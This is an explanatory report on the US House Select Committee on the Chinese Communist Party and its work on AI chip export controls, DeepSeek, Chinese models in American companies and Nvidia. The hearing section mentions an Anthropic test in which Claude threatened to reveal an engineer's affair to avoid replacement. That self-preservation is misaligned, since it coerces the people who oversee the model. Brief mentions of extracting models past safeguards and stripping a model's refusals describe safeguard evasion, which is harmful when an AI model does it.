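# The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and US policy on AI chips

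## What the committee is, who has led it and what it can do

The Select Committee on China (the Select Committee) is a temporary investigative committee of the US House of Representatives. Its official name is longer and refers to "Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party". On 10 January 2023, in the first days of a new Republican majority, the House created the committee to study China's economic, technological and military progress and recommend a response. It has worked on subjects including TikTok, fentanyl, forced labour and the defence of Taiwan. It has also become one of the main advocates in Congress of tighter limits on selling China AI chips, the processors, above all Nvidia's, on which companies train and run AI models. The committee cannot set those limits itself, but it investigates, publishes its findings and tries to persuade the people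 who can.

### Origins

In 2020 Kevin McCarthy, then leader of the Republican minority, tried to set up a bipartisan China panel with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi. Democrats withdrew, and Republicans formed their own China Task Force under Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the Foreign Affairs Committee. That September it published a report with 82 findings and 430 recommendations. But a party task force has no formal standing in the House and cannot compel anyone to testify.

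Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, argued in October 2022 that an independent committee would help coordinate China policy, which the House divides among many committees. Semafor's *House Republicans have major plans for China* reported that he and McCarthy both hoped to win Democratic support. It also suggested a party motive, since China was a rare foreign policy issue on which Republicans agreed, while aid to Ukraine split them. On 8 December 2022 McCarthy, by then his party's nominee for Speaker, announced the committee in an article that referred to a "new Cold War", and chose Gallagher to lead it.

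The House approved the founding resolution by 365 votes to 65. All the opponents were Democrats, but 146 Democrats, about seven in ten of those who voted, supported it (Goddard 2023, *House Democrats Back New Select Committee on China*). In the floor debate, Gallagher recalled the diplomat George Kennan's view that the Soviet threat was the greatest task American diplomacy had ever faced, and called the Chinese Communist Party a greater test (Gallagher 2023, *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States*).

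### Powers

The U.S. House of Representatives created the Select Committee through *H. Res. 11* (2023). The committee's only job is to investigate China's progress and its competition with the United States, and to submit policy recommendations. Unlike most committees, it has "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution", so it cannot amend a bill, vote on one or send one to the House floor. In most other respects it has the authority of a standing (permanent) committee.

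That mandate lasted only until the end of the 118th Congress, the two-year term that began in January 2023. The House renewed it in January 2025 in the rules for the 119th Congress but changed its wording, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). The first mandate was to investigate the state of the party's progress. The new one presumes that the party is a threat and is to make recommendations on "countering the economic, technological, security, and ideological threats" that the party poses to the United States and its allies. The change gave the committee no additional power over bills.

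The committee's strongest power is the subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. House rules give this power to committees and let them delegate it. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Committee Rules* delegate it to the chair without conditions, so the chair needed neither a vote nor notice to the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 118th Congress* (2023), a law firm's guide, describes stricter requirements at the Armed Services Committee, where a majority of the members voting had to approve a subpoena and the ranking member had to have notice of it.

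A committee can enforce a subpoena "only as authorized or directed" by the full House, as Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) explains. The chair can issue a subpoena alone, but a company that refuses to comply faces legal consequences only if a majority of the House agrees to pursue it.

Much of the committee's inquiry starts with a letter, which the recipient has no legal duty to answer. The pressure to respond comes from publicity and the possibility of a subpoena. On 8 July 2026, for example, the committee announced that its chair had written to Ted Leonsis, owner of the Washington Capitals and Wizards sports teams, to ask about his company's partnership with the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

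At hearings, the chair puts every witness under oath, and the minority may call at least one witness. The committee can also take depositions, which are sworn answers outside a hearing. Two members are enough to receive testimony, but a formal committee report requires a majority of the members to be present and a majority vote. Each member's vote is recorded, and dissenters may attach their own views. The chair can send a letter without such a vote, so it helps to check who agreed to any document that bears the committee's name.

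The committee may also look at secret material. *H. Res. 11* authorised it to study intelligence agencies' sources and methods where they are relevant to its subject. Its reports must be unclassified but may have classified annexes, so outsiders cannot always check all the evidence behind a finding.

When the Select Committee wants a law, such as a ban on selling a particular chip to China, one of its members introduces a bill, as any representative may. The Speaker refers the bill to the standing committee that covers the subject, which for export controls is Foreign Affairs. If the chair of Foreign Affairs never schedules a vote, the bill usually dies. If Foreign Affairs approves it, the bill still has to pass the House and the Senate and get the president's signature.

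A person quoted in a 2024 press report, *For committee behind TikTok bill, influence may be short-lived*, said of the committee's members that "they have a bully pulpit, they have subpoena power", but that they must persuade other committees to legislate. The same person said this arrangement was deliberate and came out of talks with senior Republicans. These included McCaul and Mike Rogers, the chair of Armed Services, who both had jurisdictions to protect.

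The TikTok law shows that the arrangement can work well when a standing committee is willing. On 5 March 2024, Gallagher and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 two days later, the House passed it the following week, and President Biden signed a revised version in April as part of a foreign aid package.

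The Select Committee can also influence legislation through its members' seats on other committees. *H. Res. 11* exempted service on the Select Committee from the usual limit on committee seats, so its members keep their places on the committees that do write laws. Rob Wittman of Virginia sits on both the Select Committee and Armed Services. He told Roll Call in 2024 that the Select Committee's recommendations on Taiwan continued to "direct and inform" the work of Armed Services on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill to which members often attach other measures.

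### Leaders and members

Gallagher chaired the committee from January 2023 to April 2024. He had been a Marine Corps intelligence officer, deployed twice to Iraq, and had written a doctoral dissertation on the Cold War. Harris (2023), in *GOP pick to lead House China committee vows to win*, reported that his announced priorities were Chinese military modernisation, threats to Taiwan and defence supply chains, a list that did not include AI chips. ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024) credited the committee in this period with warning Wall Street and Silicon Valley about their investments in China, and with getting the Department of Homeland Security to inspect more small packages for goods made with forced labour. The article judged that the committee's most consequential work, a more confrontational policy towards China, might already be done.

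Gallagher's departure had little to do with China. In February 2024 he cast a decisive vote against impeaching Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, which angered many Republicans, and days later he said he would not run again. In March he announced that he would leave before his term ended, but he delayed his exit until he had voted for aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan on 20 April. Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, hired him that August to head its defence business.

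Speaker Mike Johnson named John Moolenaar of Michigan as the next chair on 25 March 2024, and Moolenaar took over when Gallagher left. He was already interested in industry and supply chains. Roll Call noted that he had introduced a bill to keep companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party from claiming green-energy tax benefits. In November 2024 he told The Washington Times (2024) that his priorities for the rest of the year were a biotechnology security bill, limits on American investment in China, and the customs exemption for small packages. For the following year he wanted to reset trade policy, partly to keep critical technologies from reaching China. The Office of the Speaker (2025) confirmed him for a second Congress in February 2025. Under him the committee has turned to AI, publishing a report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in April 2025 and questioning Nvidia.

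Moolenaar's position became more delicate once a president of his own party was making China policy. Early in Donald Trump's second term, NOTUS, a Washington news site, found Republicans largely unwilling to push back on Trump's moves. Some Democrats saw the freeze on foreign aid as a gift to Beijing, while Moolenaar described it as an opportunity for new ideas about American soft power.

Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, was ranking member from 2023 until January 2026, when he stepped down while running for the Senate. He worked closely with both chairs, but on taking the post he urged colleagues to avoid "dangerous rhetoric", according to the South China Morning Post's *11 Democrats named to US-China competition panel*.

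His successor is Ro Khanna of California. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, named Khanna on 5 January 2026 (Office of the House Democratic Leader, *Leader Jeffries Statement on the House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*, 2026), and the handover was due later that month (Northey, *Khanna becomes top Dem on minerals-focused China panel*, 2026). Khanna is a progressive whose district includes parts of Silicon Valley, and critical minerals are one of his main causes. He had opposed the effort to force the sale of TikTok, the committee's best-known achievement (The Star, *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats*, 2026). In September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington, Khanna planned a "shadow hearing" on human rights in China with Representative Jim McGovern (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *MEDIA ADVISORY*,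 2026). The minority resorts to these unofficial events because only the chair can call a real hearing.

The Clerk of the House's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States* gives the party ratio as 13 to 11. One Democratic seat was vacant after Mikie Sherrill left Congress in November 2025, and Tom Suozzi of New York filled it in June 2026.

| Party | Leader | Other members |
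|---|---|---|
| Republican (13) | John Moolenaar (Michigan), chair | Andy Barr (Kentucky), Gus Bilirakis (Florida), Neal Dunn (Florida), Carlos Gimenez (Florida), Ashley Hinson (Iowa), Dusty Johnson (South Dakota), Young Kim (California), Darin LaHood (Illinois), Nathaniel Moran (Texas), Dan Newhouse (Washington), Zach Nunn (Iowa), Rob Wittman (Virginia) |
| Democratic (11) | Ro Khanna (California), ranking member | Shontel Brown (Ohio), André Carson (Indiana), Kathy Castor (Florida), Raja Krishnamoorthi (Illinois), Seth Moulton (Massachusetts), Greg Stanton (Arizona), Haley Stevens (Michigan), Tom Suozzi (New York), Jill Tokuda (Hawaii), Ritchie Torres (New York) |

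### Renewal in January 2027

The current members may be the committee's last. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and the Select Committee's mandate expires with the current Congress in early January 2027. The committee will then cease to exist unless the new majority renews it in the House rules or by a separate resolution.

Eleanor Mueller and Nicholas Wu reported in Semafor on 11 November that Democrats on the Foreign Affairs Committee were urging party leaders to scrap the select committee, arguing that other committees were better placed to do its work. Jeffries said he would discuss the question with the incoming committee leaders. Gregory Meeks, who is likely to chair Foreign Affairs, was among those trying to bring the select committee's work under it, according to Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026), a Taiwanese news report of 22 November.

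Moolenaar had already argued for renewal in a statement of 9 November (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026), citing nearly four years of bipartisan work and "the high-stakes technology competition in AI". Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's White House, and Michael Wessel, a consultant, made a fuller argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*. They grant that the committee overlaps with Foreign Affairs, Armed Services and two existing China commissions, but argue that each standing committee covers only its own part of China policy and that the two commissions are not made up entirely of members of Congress.

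That reply is only partly convincing for chip policy, because Foreign Affairs already has jurisdiction over export controls, and investigators who worked there would work alongside the people who can advance a bill. But the House would lose a separate staff that works only on China, and a chair who can press the issue when Foreign Affairs would rather not.

Renewal might also change the committee's focus. Doshi and Wessel propose five priorities: rebuilding American industry, defence against subsidised Chinese exports, human rights, alliances, and a realistic approach to cooperation with Beijing. Chip controls are not one of the five, and AI appears under the last, as a problem that nobody can solve without China.

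### The export rules behind the chip debate

Export controls forbid companies to sell certain goods or technology abroad, or require them to get a government licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on AI chips. Exporters must check the product against a list of technical descriptions, then check the destination and the buyer. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, even when another buyer in the same country would not need one. The rules can also cover products made abroad with American technology, which matters because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's leading chips.

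A licence requirement can block nearly all sales or barely restrict them, depending on how officials treat the applications. They refuse nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", but may approve sales that meet set conditions under "case-by-case review". BIS can switch from one policy to the other by issuing a rule, and can impose a new requirement on a single company by letter, without a vote in Congress. The Select Committee's influence on chips therefore depends on persuading the administration to use this discretion or Congress to limit it.

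Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit under the limits. The October 2022 rules covered a chip if it passed a threshold for computing power and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's H800 kept most of the H100's computing power but cut the exchange rate to 400, so the rules did not cover it. A year later BIS dropped the data-rate test and relied on computing power, which brought the H800 under the rules. Nvidia then released the H20, which had far less computing power but fast memory, which helps run trained models. The table lists these changes up to the BIS rule of January 2026.

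| Nvidia chip | When Washington allowed sales to China | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and H100 | A100 until August 2022; H100 never | A government letter to Nvidia in August 2022 required licences; the October 2022 rules made the limits general |
| H800 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | The October 2023 rules dropped the data-rate test |
| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025; again, under licence, from August 2025 | BIS required a licence in April 2025; the administration reversed course in July |
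| H200 | Under licence, from January 2026 | Trump announced the opening in December 2025; BIS adopted case-by-case review the next month |
| Blackwell | Not allowed | Trump left it out of the December 2025 opening, and the January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial |

US permission to export a chip to China does not guarantee a sale. After the US government again allowed H20 sales to China in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged domestic companies from buying the chip.

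## Written investigations: DeepSeek and Chinese AI models

The committee's best-known work on AI is *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report published on 16 April 2025 that calls the Chinese company DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". Liang Wenfeng, who also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that could match OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tasks. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.6 million, far below what American developers spend, and technology shares fell sharply.

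Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi released the report together. It has about eleven pages of text and makes four findings, on user data, censorship, distillation and chips. Most of the evidence comes from press reports, security firms and one analysts' newsletter. The committee added Chinese corporate filings and what American AI companies had told it.

The filings support the report's account of who owns DeepSeek. Liang controls the partnership that holds 99% of the company, and High-Flyer gave it $420 million and access to a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The committee had less evidence of DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state. It pointed out, for example, that the company operates in a state-subsidised technology district and that Liang studied under a researcher whose work includes drone swarms.

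### User data

The committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms that the data goes to China. The app collects chat histories, device details and typing patterns. Chinese law can compel companies to share such data with the authorities.

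The evidence for the China Mobile link comes from Feroot Security, a firm whose researchers found code in DeepSeek's web login page that connects to the telecoms company. The committee conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", but on the same page it called the website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". Its evidence shows that Chinese agencies could obtain the data, but not that they have.

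This finding applies to DeepSeek's app and website. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, and Gizmodo pointed out that American companies can run it on servers in the United States. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that American AI companies also collect users' data without explaining how they use it (Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). That is a fair point about privacy, but it does not address the committee's concern about which government can demand the data.

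### The 85% figure

The committee wrote that DeepSeek's chatbot "alters or suppresses" answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. It introduced the figure with "it has been reported" and cited *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, a blog post by Ian Webster. Webster is chief executive of Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models.

Webster wrote some questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party was likely to censor, then used AI to generate more, for a total of 1,360. One question was how to get around media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. He sent all the questions to R1 through an outside service. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Webster had noticed that it skipped this step when it gave a stock patriotic reply. He therefore counted any response without visible reasoning as censored, which came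 to about 85% of them.

In Promptfoo's test, R1 refused most of a set of questions chosen to provoke refusals. The test did not measure how often R1 refuses ordinary political questions or requests in general. It also did not count answers in which R1 reasoned at length and then slanted its conclusion. The refusals were also inconsistent. Reporters at Ars Technica got detailed answers to some prompts that Promptfoo had recorded as refusals, according to *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, Kowatek's repost of their article.

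Some of the censorship happens in the app and some in the model. Fortune (2025) found that the app would start to write an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete it and display an apology. A company that runs its own copy of R1 avoids the app's filter, but not any bias from the model's training. Webster thought the built-in censorship was crude and easy to get around, for instance by asking for a work of fiction.

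A US government test later supported the general finding. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that three DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. This is better evidence than the 85% figure because it includes a comparison, which Webster had left for a later post.

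### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models, and DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller ones. But OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. The committee concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had done so.

The committee relied on meetings with unnamed American executives, who expressed "high confidence", and on a letter from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. It also said that R1's phrasing resembled that of its own models. The committee added, without a footnote, that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels.

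OpenAI can see what its customers do, so its evidence deserves weight. But it competes with DeepSeek, and the committee did not publish the full letter. The similar phrasing proves little, since ChatGPT's answers are all over the internet and any developer that collects web pages will pick some up. In its summary, the committee called the distillation "unlawful" and "stealing", but the body of the report identified only a violation of companies' terms of service. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* called OpenAI's complaint ironic because lawsuits accuse the company of training on other people's work.

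The two parties described the report differently. Republicans wrote in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". Democrats wrote in the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) that it "was likely trained" this way, which is closer to the report. The Republican release also changed the censorship figure to "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses" and accused Nvidia of "corporate complicity". The Democrats left out both points.

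DeepSeek gave its own account in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company wrote that it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs to the training data for R1's base model. It acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that its own model might have learned from them indirectly.

In February 2026 OpenAI alleged in a memo to the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had hidden their access behind third-party services, according to a Reuters report quoted by The News. The same month Anthropic, the developer of Claude, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges in all and attributed more than 150,000 of them to DeepSeek.

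In September 2026 the National Security Agency and two other federal agencies concluded that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). There is now little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models, but how much R1 drew on OpenAI's models remains unknown because nobody has published a measurement.

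### DeepSeek's chips

The committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted from export". Some of the chips on the committee's list had previously been legal to sell to China, including the H20, which had needed a licence only since that week.

The numbers came from *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis wrote that High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, and believed DeepSeek had access to "around 50,000" chips from Nvidia's next generation, Hopper. The committee's total was "at least 60,000". The table sorts the chips by the rules in force when DeepSeek or High-Flyer probably acquired them.

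| Nvidia chip | Estimated number | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes: High-Flyer bought them before the controls began |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No |

On this estimate, about 50,000 of the 60,000 chips were probably legal purchases. Only the H100s suggest smuggling, and *DeepSeek*, a report by the German technology site heise online, described them as coming from the grey market. But it is uncertain whether they were smuggled. Patel and colleagues wrote that the chips were in several locations and that DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. If some of the H100s were in foreign data centres and DeepSeek rented time on them, that would have been remote access, which the committee wanted the government to start controlling.

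DeepSeek says it trained its models on H800s, using 2,048 for V3 and 512 for the additional training that turned V3 into R1. Its $5.6 million figure covers only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Nvidia's internal records, which the committee later obtained, also refer to H800s. The evidence that DeepSeek trained its best-known models on smuggled chips is thin, though none of this rules out their use for other work.

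In a July 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote that its earlier report had detailed how H20s "directly enabled the development" of R1, but the report had only listed the H20 among the chips DeepSeek probably had.

The report also discussed smuggling through Singapore. Nvidia attributed a large share of its revenue to Singapore, but shipments there made up less than 2% of the total. The committee asked whether Chinese buyers were diverting the rest. Nvidia said it ships products sold through Singapore to other places, including the United States and Taiwan, but not to China.

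The committee wrote that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. But according to the Reuters headline in the committee's footnote, the charge was fraud, and the media had linked the case to Nvidia chips.

### Recommendations and replies

Most of the committee's recommendations concerned chips. It wanted to:

- expand export controls to cover the H20 and similar chips, and give BIS more money to enforce them
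- control remote access to American chips in data centres
- reward whistleblowers who report violations
- require a way to verify a chip's location before it goes to a country with a high risk of diversion
- ban federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models.

The committee also urged national security agencies to track China's progress towards highly advanced AI and to plan for surprises. The evidence on chips supports some of these proposals better than others. If DeepSeek bought most of its chips legally, stricter enforcement would not have prevented those purchases, but tighter rules might have.

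On the day of the report, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Nvidia to ask which customers in China and 11 other Asian countries had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and who ultimately used them. They singled out Malaysia and Singapore and set a deadline of 30 April. They also asked for Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek and its contracts with restricted Chinese entities, according to *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*, a summary by the law firm Mintz.

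Nvidia replied publicly that it follows "the government's directions to the letter", according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2025). DeepSeek did not respond to journalists' questions.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had warned in March against dismissing DeepSeek's achievements as theft and propaganda. It credited the company with "genuine technological breakthroughs of its own". The committee hardly discussed DeepSeek's engineering, although it called the company's emergence a warning that China could innovate quickly despite American restrictions. If good engineering explains part of DeepSeek's success, chip controls and defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers less than the report implies.

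### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

The committee eventually obtained Nvidia's records on DeepSeek, which Moolenaar described in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 January 2026 (House Select Committee on China, 2026). According to the letter, Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently by designing algorithms, software and hardware to work together. An internal report said V3 had needed only 2.788 million hours of H800 computing time. Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's models for its own business customers.

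The documents cover 2024, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters story in The Standard. They are stronger evidence than most of what the committee had in 2025 because they come from Nvidia, but they do not show that Nvidia broke the law. Moolenaar acknowledged that DeepSeek had looked like a civilian company at the time and was not on any US blacklist, and that Nvidia had given it "standard technical support". DeepSeek had already published the figure for computing time in its paper on V3.

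Moolenaar argued that the case showed why Nvidia could not reliably keep its chips from the Chinese military. He cited the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, which had found military procurement records that mentioned DeepSeek. He asked Lutnick to strictly enforce the new H200 rule's ban on military use, even if that stopped H200 sales to China altogether.

His argument is incomplete because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Their use in a Chinese military hospital does not show that DeepSeek works for the military, or that the military has access to DeepSeek's chips. Still, help for a civilian developer can end up benefiting the armed forces, as the hospital's use of the models shows. Nvidia replied that China has "more than enough domestic chips" for military purposes and would be foolish to depend on American ones.

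Moolenaar also asked Commerce to propose rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States, citing a test by the security firm CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike ran R1 on its own computers and asked it to write code. When a prompt mentioned subjects the party considers sensitive, such as Uyghurs or Falun Gong, the code was up to 50% more likely to contain severe security flaws. CrowdStrike could not determine why, so the result does not prove sabotage.

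### Chinese models in American companies

By then the committee was shifting its focus from DeepSeek's app to American companies that build products on Chinese models. In April 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation. They wrote first to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July to the delivery company DoorDash. In the letter to Airbnb they cited the DeepSeek report as evidence that Chinese models manipulate information, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*.

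The two chairs published their findings on 20 November 2026, as the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced. All three companies had provided documents and briefed staff, which gave the investigators first-hand evidence that the DeepSeek report had mostly lacked:

- Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
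- Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's main model, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.

None of this is illegal, and the chairs did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. The chairs found that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

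The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compared this with the spread of Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They made 12 recommendations, including that the government support an American open-weight alternative and that companies be required to document which models their products contain. The committee chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

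Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, welcomed the report and said that companies will always ignore security to save money (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Chinese industry experts had already criticised the investigation in August, calling it politically driven and warning that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times, 2026, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and hardly neutral, but the chairs' own findings support the point about cost.

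The companies' evidence also weakens the comparison with Huawei. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer withdraws later versions. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). On dependence, the chairs replied that customers will want newer versions, and that Chinese developers have begun to attach stricter commercial terms to them.

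Hidden flaws are a more serious concern, because running a model on American servers does not remove them. The chairs also warned that criminals could misuse Chinese models. The newest model from Zhipu, a company on the Entity List, can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and testers cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A ban on federal use would not help against such misuse, because attackers could still download the model.

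## Hearings and sworn interviews: AI competition and Nvidia

The committee also questions people directly at public hearings and in closed-door interviews. Its hearings on AI have mostly collected expert opinion. Its latest inquiry, into Nvidia's sales to a Singapore company called Megaspeed, has relied mainly on interviews.

### What each format can reveal

At a public hearing, each member usually has five minutes to question the invited witnesses. Most witnesses are experts or advocates whose views the committee already knows. A hearing can show what informed people think and where they disagree, but five minutes is rarely enough to get facts out of a reluctant witness.

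A transcribed interview takes place in private and can last all day, so members and staff can return to a question until they get an answer. Witnesses normally attend voluntarily and often do not take an oath, though Nvidia's executives testified under oath. Lying to congressional investigators is a crime with or without an oath.

Until a committee releases the transcript, the public has only the participants' accounts of what the witness said. Even a full transcript records only what the witness was willing to say under oath, and investigators still need documents or other witnesses to check it. "I do not recall" is a particularly safe answer for a witness because it is hard to disprove.

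### The June 2025 hearing on AI

The committee held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead" on 25 June 2025. The witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments.

Clark and Beall both wanted strong controls on chip exports, but they described the competition with China differently. Clark argued that the United States could win by building AI that was both powerful and safe, and expected transformative systems by about the end of 2026. Beall wanted America to win the contest for economic and military advantage, but he thought no country could win a separate race to build uncontrollable superintelligence.

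Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced AI system and leave the whole world to contend with it. Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe. Clark took questions about an Anthropic test in which its model Claude, placed in a fictional company, threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. He said nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tried blackmail.

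The hearing gave the risks of advanced AI far more attention than the DeepSeek report had. It was less useful as a test of chip policy because no chip company testified, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls are meant to slow.

The Foreign Affairs Committee held a separate hearing on 14 January 2026. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, gave testimony titled *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026).

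### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed is a cloud company that buys chips and rents out their computing power. Moolenaar says it bought more than $12 billion of Nvidia's chips. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the sales at "a few billion dollars", according to *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Nobody disputes that Nvidia sold Megaspeed large numbers of chips and later stopped. Some of those chips allegedly ended up in China. *WRAPUP 8-Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*, the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. The subpoena does not mean that the company is a suspect.

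The second allegation concerns Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and prosecutors have not charged her with any offence. Jensen Huang has testified that he had a business and an intimate relationship with her. The committees want to know whether she obtained sensitive information from him and whether he did favours for her company.

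Megaspeed was not on the Entity List when Nvidia stopped selling to it, so the sales were not automatically illegal. If Megaspeed diverted chips to China, Nvidia's responsibility would depend largely on what it knew or should have noticed, which was the subject of much of the questioning.

### How the committees got their interviews

On 5 November 2026 Moolenaar, Foreign Affairs chair Brian Mast and Intelligence Committee chair Rick Crawford wrote to Jensen Huang, asking him to give a closed-door briefing on 18 November. The Select Committee's announcement, *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026), called Alice Huang "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset", which made a suspicion sound more settled than it was.

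A week later the three chairs sent Huang a second request and also wrote to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang resigned as chief executive that day, 12 November, and returned on 23 November.

Huang sat for his interview on 1 December and Teter on 2 December. Moolenaar, Mast and their committees' senior Democrats, Khanna and Gregory Meeks, questioned both men. Moolenaar and Mast released Huang's 253-page transcript on 4 December and Teter's on 7 December.

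### Huang's answers

On the evening of Huang's interview, the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee published its own summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The majority wrote in one heading that Huang "Finally Admits AI Chip Diversion Exists"; in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

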